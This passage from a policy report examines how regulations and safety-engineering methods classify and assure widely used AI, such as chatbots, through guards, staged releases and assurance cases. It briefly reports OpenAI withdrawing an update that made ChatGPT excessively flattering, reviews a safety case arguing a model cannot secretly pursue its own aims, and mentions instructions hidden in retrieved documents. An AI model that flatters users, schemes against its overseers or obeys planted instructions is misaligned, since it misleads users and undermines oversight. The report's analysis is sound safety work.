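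The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027, also sorts products by their role in security. Most are in a default class, and their makers can assess them themselves. "Important" products such as browsers and antivirus programs are in a stricter group, and firewalls are in an even stricter one that requires an outside assessment. Smartcards are among the few "critical" products. The law's criteria include whether a product could disrupt or damage many others, but the law deals with security more than with safety.

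Financial regulators go furthest in asking what would happen if a supplier failed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors consider how many important financial institutions rely on a supplier, whether they use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers to finance under a similar scheme. A hospital that relies on one of these cloud providers gets some indirect benefit from this supervision, but nobody designates critical suppliers for hospitals.

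### Who chooses the class

In many of these schemes, the organisation that would face the stricter duties makes the first decision about whether they apply. Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption for minor tasks must document its assessment, which the authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified the database entry but still require it. Aviation is stricter because developers need the regulator's agreement to treat software as having no effect on safety.

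There is a good case for letting providers classify their own systems first, because they know the most about them and no authority has the staff to classify every program that sorts CVs. Providers do not always choose the lowest class. Anthropic adopted its third level before it was sure it had to. The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million European users, just above the threshold, which brought it under the same rules as ChatGPT.

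Companies still have a financial incentive to classify their systems as lower-risk. Suppose that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost a small company €300,000, and that the authorities have a 1 in 20 chance of noticing if it wrongly claims to be exempt. A company that cared only about money would comply only if the penalty for being caught were above €6 million. But for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for breaching these requirements is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €150,000. The authorities could also order it to withdraw the product, which might be a stronger deterrent.

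The way a provider describes an AI system can affect whether it is classed as high-risk. *High risk AI system guidance published (2026)*, a commentary for businesses, advises providers to keep their contracts and promotional material consistent, or a system could end up in the high-risk class "inadvertently". This is reasonable legal advice and may discourage companies from promoting dangerous uses, but a provider can follow it without making the system any safer.

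Ruling out high-risk uses can also reduce what a provider must share with other companies. If another company turns the provider's system into a high-risk one, the amended Act normally requires the provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes with that company and give it access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should change the system in that way. A separate rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will provide, but a hospital that built on a chatbot against its maker's wishes would be in a poor position to negotiate such an agreement.

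Under its own framework, an AI company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the rules. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but Khlaaf and West's objection to companies judging their own risks still fully applies.

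### ChatGPT under every scheme

The table gives ChatGPT's likely position under each scheme in late 2026. Several entries are judgements, because the guidelines are unfinished or the class depends on the particular customer.

| Scheme | What it looks at | ChatGPT's position | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Unsettled; the duties start in December 2027 | OpenAI |
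| US high-impact AI | Use by a federal agency | Only for particular uses | The agency |
| Medical-device law | Intended medical purpose | Probably not a device as sold | OpenAI |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Computing power or designation | Almost certainly covered, through its models | OpenAI, which must notify the Commission |
| OpenAI's own framework | Tests of dangerous abilities | High for biology and chemistry in its agent | OpenAI |
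| California's frontier law | Computing power and revenue | Almost certainly covered | OpenAI |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly EU users | Very large search engine | The Commission, from OpenAI's figures |
| US critical software | Privileges on a computer | Probably not, for the ordinary chatbot | Federal agencies, using NIST's definition |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security role of a product | Its apps are probably in the default class | OpenAI |
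| EU financial suppliers | Dependence of financial firms | Not on the first list | Financial supervisors |

In the first row, ChatGPT's risk class may depend on the wording of OpenAI's usage policy. The October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit "without human review". Under the Commission's draft, a high-risk use remains high-risk even when a human is involved, so a policy that allows recruitment decisions with human review may not exclude recruitment at all, and ChatGPT could be high-risk. If OpenAI banned those uses altogether and said so in all its materials, ChatGPT might no longer be high-risk, even though its code hadn't changed.

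The schemes overlap most for catastrophes. The AI Act, California's law and OpenAI's own framework all require OpenAI to consider whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Everyday harm gets less attention. For example, ChatGPT could persuade someone with chest pain to stay at home, and that person could die. ChatGPT is probably not a medical device, general health advice is not a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and a single death is not a catastrophe under California's law. The Digital Services Act does require OpenAI to assess risks to physical well-being, though perhaps only for search, and it sets no maximum rate for such deaths.

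The family could sue, and the law is becoming more favourable to such claimants. EU liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable if a defect injures someone. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Such laws give companies a reason to be careful whatever class their product is in. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the claimant has to show what caused it.

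Nobody could bring that claim over ten million people each losing a little sleep. The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering this kind of harm, because it requires an assessment of effects on mental well-being. But it protects only users in the EU and leaves OpenAI to propose how to measure those effects.

Growing reliance on an AI system is also easy to miss. The American memorandum handles this better than the other schemes because it requires agencies to monitor changes in how they use an AI system and treats a significant change of context as a modification. However, this duty covers only AI that agencies have already classed as high-impact. If staff gradually come to depend on an assistant that started out drafting routine letters, the duty does not apply until someone notices the change and classes the assistant as high-impact.

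None of the ten schemes covers errors that rival models share, because each scheme classifies one product, model, use or supplier at a time. A financial supervisor might confirm that a bank could replace its chatbot supplier within a week without checking whether the new chatbot would give the same wrong answers as the old one.

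## How to assure AI that is widely used but not classed as critical

A company with a popular AI assistant can use many of the methods of safety engineering even if no law requires it to. It can check the model's output while the model runs, try each new version on a few users first, and keep looking for harm after the wider release. It can also write down why it thinks these precautions are enough and ask someone else to look for mistakes in the reasoning. These methods work without a full understanding of the model, but they rest on assumptions that are harder to meet for a chatbot than for a machine with one job.

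### Four states of a system

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the possible precautions with a four-state model. A system may be working, in an error that has not yet had consequences, in a safe failure, or in an unsafe failure that causes loss. For the hospital agent that updates patients' records, the states might be:

| State | Example | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent makes correct changes | None needed |
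| Error | It has drafted a change that deletes a penicillin allergy but has not saved it | A check rejects the draft |
| Safe failure | The agent has stopped, and staff update the records themselves | Staff correct the fault and restart it |
| Loss | A nurse trusts the altered record and gives penicillin | Doctors treat the patient, and staff search for other altered records |

Engineers can try to prevent errors, catch them before they do damage, or limit the damage and recover from it. Bloomfield and Rushby think prevention cannot be the main strategy for AI, because nobody understands learned models well enough to justify claiming they contain few faults. Catching errors works if engineers can define them precisely. Recovery suits products whose failures, such as a bad recipe, are tolerable and reversible, but it cannot reverse a death.

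In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and adjustments to the model, and did not mention separate guards or layers of defence. Practice has moved on somewhat since then. Anthropic, for example, uses filters to block help with weapons, but these filters do not protect the patient with the allergy.

### Guards

A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Working out a hospital's staff rota under hundreds of constraints is difficult, but a short conventional program can check a finished rota against all of them, however the AI produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain area. A conventional navigation system can track its position and take over at the boundary, so engineers can make a strong case for the drone's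 safety without understanding the AI that flies it.

The hospital agent could have a similar guard. A conventional program could refuse to delete any allergy until a pharmacist confirms the change.

No conventional program can judge whether a chatbot's reply about chest pain is dangerous. A guard that checks such replies has to interpret them, so it needs AI too, and its developers have the same difficulty showing that it works. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI checkers be built differently from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable. This is hard to achieve, because a developer with a more reliable model would normally put it in the product. The recommendation makes more sense when the checker has an easier task, such as detecting a dose of medicine in a reply and passing it to a conventional program.

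A guard also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations about medicines, and the guard misses one dangerous reply in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the bad reply, a dangerous reply gets through in one conversation in a million. But suppose 1 per cent of the dangerous replies involve something that both the model and the guard get wrong, such as a brand name that means different drugs in different countries. A dangerous reply then gets through about once in 91,000 conversations, or eleven times as often. Leading models share many errors, so a developer should not assume independence.

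Even a low rate of false alarms causes problems in a widely used system. A guard that caught 99 of the imaginary chatbot's 100 daily cases of serious harm, but wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in 1,000, would interrupt about a million harmless conversations a day. Some of these interruptions could do harm, such as by withholding first-aid advice. If staff reviewed every blocked conversation, only about one in 10,000 would involve serious harm.

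Many developers build protection into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This often works, but the model decides whether to refuse using the same interpretation of the conversation that it uses to answer. If it mistakes a real question about an overdose for dialogue in a novel, it may answer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails help, but say nobody can assure the benefit. They worry that as models improve, developers will trust them and remove the external checks. They would like makers of general-purpose models to provide programming interfaces through which others can attach their own guards.

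### Layers and diversity

Nuclear power stations often have three layers of protection. The ordinary control system runs the plant. If conditions drift too far, a limitation system brings them back while the plant keeps operating. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system and make it simple enough to assure. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of disruptive emergency shutdowns.

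An AI assistant could copy this arrangement. An AI checker might rewrite doubtful replies about medicines, and a conventional program might then block any reply that still gave a dose above an official maximum. The checker could make these crude blocks rare enough for users to tolerate.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss using several guards for a self-driving car, each suited to particular conditions, with a detector that chooses between them. A chatbot's developer could similarly use different guards for different topics, but would then rely heavily on the detector, which would have to detect the change of topic if someone mentioned chest pain halfway through a conversation about cooking.

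Diverse components generally make a system safer, though nobody can say by how much in a given case. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors were enough to detect her, but the car's method of combining their data was poor. Radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

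For some decisions, the developer can check a model by comparing its answers to nearly identical inputs. A bank could submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and investigate if the answers differed. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not an error that affects both versions equally.

### Releasing a new version in stages

By the 3/r rule, a developer needs about 30 million harm-free conversations to be 95 per cent confident that a new version causes serious harm in fewer than one conversation in ten million. If 1 per cent of a billion daily conversations go to the new version, collecting them takes three days. By comparison, the example fleet of 500 airliners needed its whole working life to fly 30 million hours.

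The trial also limits the damage. If the true rate were one in ten million, the new version would harm about three people on average during the three days, compared with 300 if everyone had received it at once.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this way of building confidence "bootstrapping", in which each period of safe use supports a longer or larger one. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience without strong prior reasons to think the system has no faults. A chatbot's developer is close to relying on tests and experience alone. By the 50–50 rule, 30 million harm-free conversations make it likely only that the next 30 million will also be harm-free, and the full service handles that many in 43 minutes.

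The three-day figure also assumes that the developer finds out about every case. If it finds out about only one in a hundred, three days without a report support only the claim that the rate is below one in 100,000 conversations, which at full scale could still mean 10,000 people harmed every day. The trial would have to last 300 days to support the original claim.

Some harms take too long to appear in a three-day trial. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company may be no worse off by the end of the trial. A trial that finds no harm therefore provides no evidence about that risk, however many people took part.

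Other faults stay hidden until an event triggers them for many users at once, such as a change to a website that the assistant consults. Thirty million conversations in three days cover only three days of possible events, so if no such failure occurs, they rule out only triggers that occur about once a day or more. To show that a trigger occurs less than once a year, the developer would need about three years without such a failure, and adding users would not shorten that time.

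Repairing faults as they appear helps less if there are many rare ones. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developer of the first system will have seen essentially all its faults. The developer of the second will have seen only 1 per cent of them, and can have made the system at most 1 per cent safer.

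The imaginary chatbot is used a billion times a day, so its developer would find rare faults much sooner than most developers would. Even so, finding 63 per cent of the 100,000 faults would take a hundred days. If the developer repaired each fault perfectly the first time it caused a failure, the chatbot would still have failed about 63,000 times by then. Retraining a language model may also introduce new faults.

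### Watching for trouble and turning back

A developer can find safety problems before anyone is hurt. Engineers of self-driving cars use safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims behind a safety argument still hold. The main claim might be that a car will not hit pedestrians, and a smaller one that it keeps at least a metre away from them. Cars will come too close far more often than they hit anyone, so engineers can detect a problem early.

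For an assistant, one indicator could be how often it fails to recommend urgent help to someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack. Suppose one in 1,000 of these omissions leads to serious harm. To keep serious harm below one in ten million such conversations, the omission rate must stay below one in 10,000. The developer can support that with 30,000 conversations without an omission, instead of the 30 million without serious harm needed to support the harm rate directly. The argument's weak point is the assumed rate of one in 1,000, which would have to come from medical research on people who delay treatment.

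A staged release can also reveal slow or slight harms if the developer chooses the first users at random. The developer could later ask both these users and those still on the old version how well they sleep, for example. A lasting difference larger than chance would explain would probably be due to the new version. This is much better evidence than comparing people who like chatbots with people who don't. But the two groups would have to stay on their separate versions for months, and companies often want to replace a model sooner.

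Developers also need to monitor changes in how a system is used. The National Research Council gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit, which is generally not critical to flight until pilots come to depend on it. An AI developer could track the share of questions that are medical or legal and decide in advance what share would call for a new hazard analysis.

Investigators need records of what happened. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating the logging function as critical in some systems, and point to how hard it was to prove that Horizon had failed. A chatbot's log, however, usually ends with the conversation, so the company may have a complete record of the chatbot's bad advice and never learn that the user followed it. Keeping more records also makes a theft of private conversations more damaging.

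In aviation, crews, airlines and manufacturers report incidents as well as accidents. AI developers that must report serious incidents under the AI Act can report only those they know about. A simple way for families, doctors and coroners to report suspected harm would help, though it would also produce many reports of harm that a chatbot did not cause.

A company can usually restore the previous version of an online model quickly once it finds a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users' approval was a poor guide to the update's quality because people often enjoy flattery.

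Rollback also has limits, since withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want companies to assess the service that delivers AI, including its updates, as a separate source of risk. If there is a limit on total acceptable risk, the model's answers have to be safer to make up for the risk from faulty updates.

### An argument that others can attack

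Guards, trials and indicators all produce evidence for an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby developed a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists its main parts as claims, argument, evidence, theories and "defeaters". A theory is a reusable explanation of why some kind of evidence supports some kind of claim. A defeater is a recorded doubt, which anyone can attach to any part of the argument.

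Suppose a company wants to give a new version of its assistant to 1 per cent of users for two weeks. It claims that wrong doses of medicine in the replies will seriously harm fewer than one person per ten million conversations. Part of its case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 conversation in 100 contains a dose | Logs from the current version | The new version may mention doses more often |
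| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those doses is dangerous | Pharmacists found 4 in a random sample of 10,000 | They did not know each user's age or weight |
| The guard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous doses | It caught all 3,000 in a test | Staff invented the test replies, which may be easier to catch than real mistakes |

The argument then multiplies the figures:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million conversations.

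This is ten times better than the claim requires, even if every dangerous dose that gets past the guard seriously harms someone.

That result could be wrong because the test used invented replies. If the guard caught none of the model's real mistakes, the rate would be one in 100,000, a hundred times too high. Repeating the test with 3,000 real mistakes would address this, but at a rate of 4 mistakes per 10,000 replies, the pharmacists would have to read about 7.5 million replies to find them. The company could deliberately induce mistakes in the model, which is quicker but leaves some doubt. It could also stop the assistant from giving doses of the most dangerous drugs and test the guard on the remaining replies.

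Under Assurance 2.0, the company must either refute each defeater (a doubt about the assurance case) or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay in the case so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) contrasts this with a traditional case, which contains only arguments for its conclusion. Recording doubts helps guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly evidence that supports what one already believes.

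Reviewers also ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. An absence of complaints from earlier users would add little to the case above, because most people would not trace an illness to a chatbot's advice. There might be few complaints even if the doses were dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that they cannot think of any new information that would change the conclusion. Engineers can hope to meet this standard for a reactor's shutdown system, but it is hard to see how anyone could honestly meet it for a general assistant whose users invent new uses every week. The example also covers only one hazard. A company can still make a sound case for a limited trial if it states the limits.

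### How much confidence is enough

A safety claim can involve both the rate of harm that the developer claims, such as one in ten million, and the probability that the claim is right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the probability that the claim is right to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster who predicts sunshine is right 19 times out of 20, the prediction deserves 95 per cent confidence.

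Confidence falls as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a case that an AI system did not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The part had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.

If they had 95 per cent confidence in each claim, they would have only about 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion. They doubted that developers could reach 99.3 per cent confidence when a component depends on predicting the future, and they expected a complete case to be even harder. Several independent arguments for the same claim could increase confidence in it.

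The percentages are largely expert judgement rather than measurement. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate them still improved the case, because it showed which doubts mattered most. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a more systematic way to calculate confidence from how an argument divides its claims. It also distinguishes the confidence an argument provides from the confidence a decision requires.

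The required confidence depends partly on decision criticality, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone notices and reverses it. For a new version of a chatbot, a rough estimate is

people harmed = conversations per day × chance of harm per conversation × days until withdrawal.

Suppose the new version turns out to harm one person per million conversations:

| Decision | Conversations per day | Days until withdrawal | People harmed |
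|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to 1% of users | 10 million | 3 | 30 |
| Give it to everyone | 1 billion | 3 | 3,000 |
| Give it to everyone, when the harm takes two months to notice | 1 billion | 60 | 60,000 |
| Publish the model's weights | Unknown | Withdrawal is impossible | No clear limit |

The model is the same in every row, but the company needs far better evidence to publish the weights than to start a small trial. Matching the evidence to the decision is useful for products outside the safety-critical class, because a company can scrutinize particular decisions more closely without applying an aviation standard to everything it does.

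Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) knew of no standard that sets the required rigour for the most advanced AI, as DO-178C does for flight software, so developers have to decide for themselves how much rigour is needed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing its own aims. They applied the three questions used for cars and found that the potential harm was severe, that exposure could be very wide if staff used the model on products such as Search and Android, and that it was uncertain whether people could detect and stop the harm. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour and did not have it.

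The reviewers said the gap existed across the field, not only at Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, for which a lower standard would be reasonable. In grading, the reviewers counted the billions of people who use Google's products, whereas grades under ISO 26262 do not depend on how many people use a product.

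### Lighter assurance for everyday products

Few companies could afford an Assurance 2.0 case for every product, and most products do not need one. Bloomfield and Rushby give home fridges as an example of where a lighter method is enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has developed principles-based assurance. Its technical director for assurance, Duncan A, explains in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that the NCSC publishes principles and breaks each into claims that a manufacturer can support with evidence. Manufacturers can assess themselves or have an approved laboratory check the evidence. The result is a statement of the remaining risks rather than a pass or fail.

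The method takes less work because manufacturers don't have to write a new argument each time. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) applies to any internet-connected product. Its claims include that developers test updates before distributing them, that the product has no default passwords and that it returns to a known safe state after a reset. None of the claims requires manufacturers to release updates in stages, a practice that might have limited the CrowdStrike outage.

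The document covers only resistance to attack and deliberately leaves out how well a product does its job. A chatbot app could therefore meet every claim and still recommend ten times the right dose of a drug. The method would suit claims about AI assistants such as that the developer can restore the previous version within an hour and has practised doing so. An auditor could check that easily, but the method would not make it any easier to support a claim that the assistant gives safe medical advice.

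Principles-based assurance also leaves customers to deal with any risks the manufacturer has not addressed. RISCS (2024), a British research institute that studies the human side of cybersecurity, recommended testing whether customers understand the reports and weigh the evidence sensibly when they buy. It also advised organisations to fit the assurance argument to how their staff work, instead of turning the argument's assumptions into rules. A hospital's buyers might manage this, but someone who downloads a free app will not read a risk statement, so the developer has to deal with the risks.

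Even a short list of claims would be an improvement for many consumer products. In 2007 the National Research Council noted that most consumer software came with few explicit promises, and that Google offered "no warranties whatsoever" for its services. The council wanted developers to say which properties users could rely on and to support those claims with evidence. It suggested that reviewing the evidence should cost at most a tenth as much as assembling it, so that outsiders can afford to check it.

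### Borrowing from the standards for critical AI

Standards bodies have begun to publish documents on AI in safety functions. They wrote them for machines that can injure people, but some of the ideas would also help the makers of ordinary AI assistants.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI by whether it carries out a safety function, helps engineers develop one, or does neither. Engineers must still ask whether AI in the third group could affect a safety function, for instance by increasing how often that function is needed. The developer of an AI assistant could ask the same question. For example, a chatbot that told thousands of healthy people to call an ambulance would increase the load on the dispatch system, even though the two were not connected.

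The report also distinguishes AI that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. A large language model used for open-ended advice would probably belong in the last group. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and its partner body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have been developing a fuller successor, TS 22440.

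ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, engineers should treat training data much like a component, with requirements, checks and a record of known gaps. The maker of a skin-cancer app could adopt this directly by specifying how many images of each skin colour the app needs and checking whether the training data includes them. The maker of a general-purpose model would find it harder, because the requirements are supposed to come from the product's intended use and such a model has no single use.

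UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, may be the easiest standard to borrow from. It requires a safety case and, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. It mostly leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer, so little of its approach is specific to vehicles. A chatbot company could follow it voluntarily, but it would have to choose its own indicators and decide at what thresholds it should withdraw a version. It would be wise to write down those thresholds before release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result.

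## How the classification could be changed

A pacemaker is clearly safety-critical, but it is harder to classify a security update service that can crash millions of computers, an accounting system whose figures can be used to imprison people, or a general-purpose chatbot. Regulators could respond in at least five ways. They could review a system's class as its use changes, widen the critical category, take account of how many people depend on a system, require basic assurance from all software, or grade AI models by what they can do.

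### Reviewing the class as use changes

The smallest change would be to keep classifying software by its use but to reclassify it periodically. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, written with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how American regulators could do this for AI. The regulator for a sector such as health would first screen a use for serious harms or large benefits. If it found any, it would score them, decide whether the use was highly consequential, and reassess the use from time to time. A public registry would list the decisions and let people report that a system's role had changed.

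This approach lets the regulator respond to changes outside the code. If a registry like this had covered accounting software, postmasters could have reported that the Post Office was using Horizon's figures to prosecute people. The regulator could then have moved that use to a stricter class.

Regulators would have difficulty finding out that a use has changed. They are unlikely to hear that a clerk at one hospital has stopped reading an AI agent's drafts. Each sector's regulator would also see only part of a chatbot's use. The regulators for health, education and finance might each find the risk in their own sector tolerable, and nobody would be responsible for the total risk.

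### Widening the critical category

Knight would classify more systems as critical, including the computers behind infrastructure and many systems that only carry information. The argument is that the label should depend on the consequences of failure, regardless of industry. An update service that hospitals rely on and an accounting system that can bankrupt people would both qualify.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It treats an interaction as safety-critical if it could violate one of a person's critical needs, such as when a seemingly harmless chatbot gives investment advice that ruins someone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) adds that AI could become a kind of infrastructure as companies build it into more products, so that its failures spread to whatever depends on it. The institute points out that British regulators of medicines,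 food and transport try to make sure that products work and that the public can trust them, as well as preventing accidents.

The main objection to widening the definition is that if everything is critical, nobody can use the label to decide where to look first. The few qualified assessors would also have less time for each system. Suppose a country has 200 people qualified to assess safety-critical software, each working 200 days a year. If they have 400 systems to assess, each system gets 100 days. If a wider definition raises the number to 8,000, each gets five, even a pacemaker's software, unless someone ranks the systems by danger. That ranking would bring back the distinction that the wider category was supposed to replace.

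Even software that is clearly safety-critical can be too complex for testers to check fully. Knight describes the computer system built to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had more than 650 microprocessors and over 70,000 lines of code. It passed 48 per cent of its test cases, and for many of the others the testers could not tell whether it had passed. Knight doubted that it would meet its target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

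Widening the category could also weaken the standard. A chatbot's developer cannot supply the evidence that a pacemaker's maker can, so a regulator would have to keep the chatbot off the market or accept weaker evidence. If it accepted weaker evidence, the safety-critical label would no longer guarantee the same scrutiny, and the pacemaker's maker might ask for the same concession.

One reply is that a wide category can have grades. Aviation standards already require much less of level D software than of level A. Grading answers much of the objection, but most of the newly critical systems would fall into the lowest grades, and the result would look a lot like a basic standard for all software. The supply of experts can also grow. The National Research Council recommended teaching dependability from high school onwards, though that would take years to produce more assessors.

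The objection also depends on how many systems the wider definition adds. If it added only the 50 most widely used products to the 400 already in the category, each would still get about 89 days.

### Counting the people who depend on a system

Wide reach, common-cause failure and poor recoverability could all raise a system's grade. The combination is this report's own, but others have proposed most of its parts. The Special Competitive Studies Project scores how widely a harm spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone would detect it in time. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to separate recoverable harms from permanent ones. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) observes that risks to individuals can become catastrophic for society when they accumulate or are correlated.

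A simple version would start with a system's existing grade, from 0 for none to 4 for the strictest. If a failure could seriously harm anyone, directly or through something that depends on the system, assessors would add one grade for each "yes" to these questions:

- Do more than a million people or machines depend on it?
- Could one fault affect most of them within a day?
- Would serious harm remain after the developer had corrected the fault?

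The grade could not go above 4 and could never fall, so a manufacturer couldn't get a more lenient grade by selling only a few units. ISO 26262 closes this loophole by ignoring fleet size.

The pacemaker would stay at 4. The security update service would go from 0 to 3, because CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million machines within hours and withdrawing the file did not restart them. A general chatbot would also reach 3. A film-streaming service would stay at 0 no matter how many viewers it had, because its failure would not seriously harm anyone.

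Horizon, the accounting system, would rise only to grade 1. It would gain that grade because correcting a bug did not undo a conviction. It would rise no further because thousands of postmasters, not millions, depended on its figures, and its bugs appeared in different branches at different times. Horizon was dangerous because of how the Post Office used it, and counting users does not measure that.

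A threshold of a million users is also arbitrary, and a successful app might pass it within weeks, long after its developers had made the main design decisions. A company could also sell the same chatbot under ten names to keep each below the threshold, so assessors would have to count everyone who used the shared model.

The scheme would also need data that mostly do not exist. Companies can count their users, but a regulator would need to know how heavily people use the product, which essential services rely on it, which products share a component, and how long recovery takes in practice. Developers could measure recovery time by rehearsing a failure.

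*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that financial firms sort the AI they depend on by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it. It leaves open how to use each firm's answers to assess the risk to the whole sector. If ten banks use one supplier and all name the same rival as their backup, each may be right that it could switch within a week, but the rival might be unable to take on all ten at once. Only someone who can see all ten plans would notice this problem. Firms also find it hard to monitor a model they reach over the internet, because the supplier may change the version without telling them.

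Records of past failures would help set the thresholds. In 2007 the National Research Council found no coherent source of information about software failures. It called for detailed collections of accident reports and for more software experts in accident investigations.

### A basic standard for all software

The National Research Council thought its approach would benefit all software, critical or not, with the level of assurance varying by system. One reason was the cost and frustration that poor software causes everywhere. Another was the growth of what it called accidental systems, in which critical and noncritical components end up working together without anyone planning it. One example is a nurses' station where an ordinary PC shows patients' medication records.

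A basic standard would require every developer to track defects and keep a record of each version of its code, so nobody would have to predict which product will become dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby regard similar measures as the minimum for trusting any system, since otherwise people cannot know which version a test result refers to. Stricter grades would still apply above this level. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes roughly this approach to security.

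It is hard to decide how demanding the standard should be. If a volunteer who gives away a small program can easily meet it, it may do little to prevent serious harm, but a standard demanding enough to prevent such harm will use up expertise that dangerous systems need more.

What the standard requires may matter more than how strict it is. Fujitsu already kept records of Horizon's known errors, so requiring developers to track defects would have changed nothing, but requiring them to tell their customers about those defects could have changed a great deal. The National Research Council also asked for this kind of openness, because buyers cannot judge a product without seeing the evidence for it.

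### Grading the model as well as its uses

McDermid and colleagues would assess a general-purpose AI model once for its own dangers and again in each application. The best argument for this is that an application's developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model that thousands of others also use. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommended separate risk guidance for general-purpose AI, partly because one model could fail in several high-stakes fields at once.

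Engineers who follow ISO/IEC TR 5469 already grade AI on two scales, one for its role in a safety function and one for how well existing methods can assure it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes AI that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen is spreading. This AI gets the lowest level for its role, D, because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. But neither scale measures what the AI could help someone do.

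A capability grade can also draw attention away from how people use a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that many risks come from a particular system in its setting, not from the underlying model's abilities. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives the example of letting a model look up documents, which may make its answers more accurate but also allows an attacker to hide instructions in a document. Adding document lookup would not change the model's own grade.

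According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), some systemic risks depend on how widely people deploy a system, what it has access to and how much institutions rely on it. A fairly weak but widely used model could therefore deserve more attention than a stronger one that few people use.

### The four systems compared

The table shows how each change would probably work out. The classes are judgements, since nobody has written the detailed rules.

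| Change | Pacemaker | Security update service | Accounting system used in prosecutions | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the class as use changes | Critical; no change | Critical where a hospital depends on it; the hospital prepares for a crash | Critical in court only; an independent expert checks the records before each prosecution | Depends on the use; the developer tracks what people ask it for |
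| Widen the critical category | Critical; assessors may have less time for it | Critical; the whole product must meet a safety standard | Critical; so must the part that sells stamps | Critical; the developer cannot supply the usual evidence |
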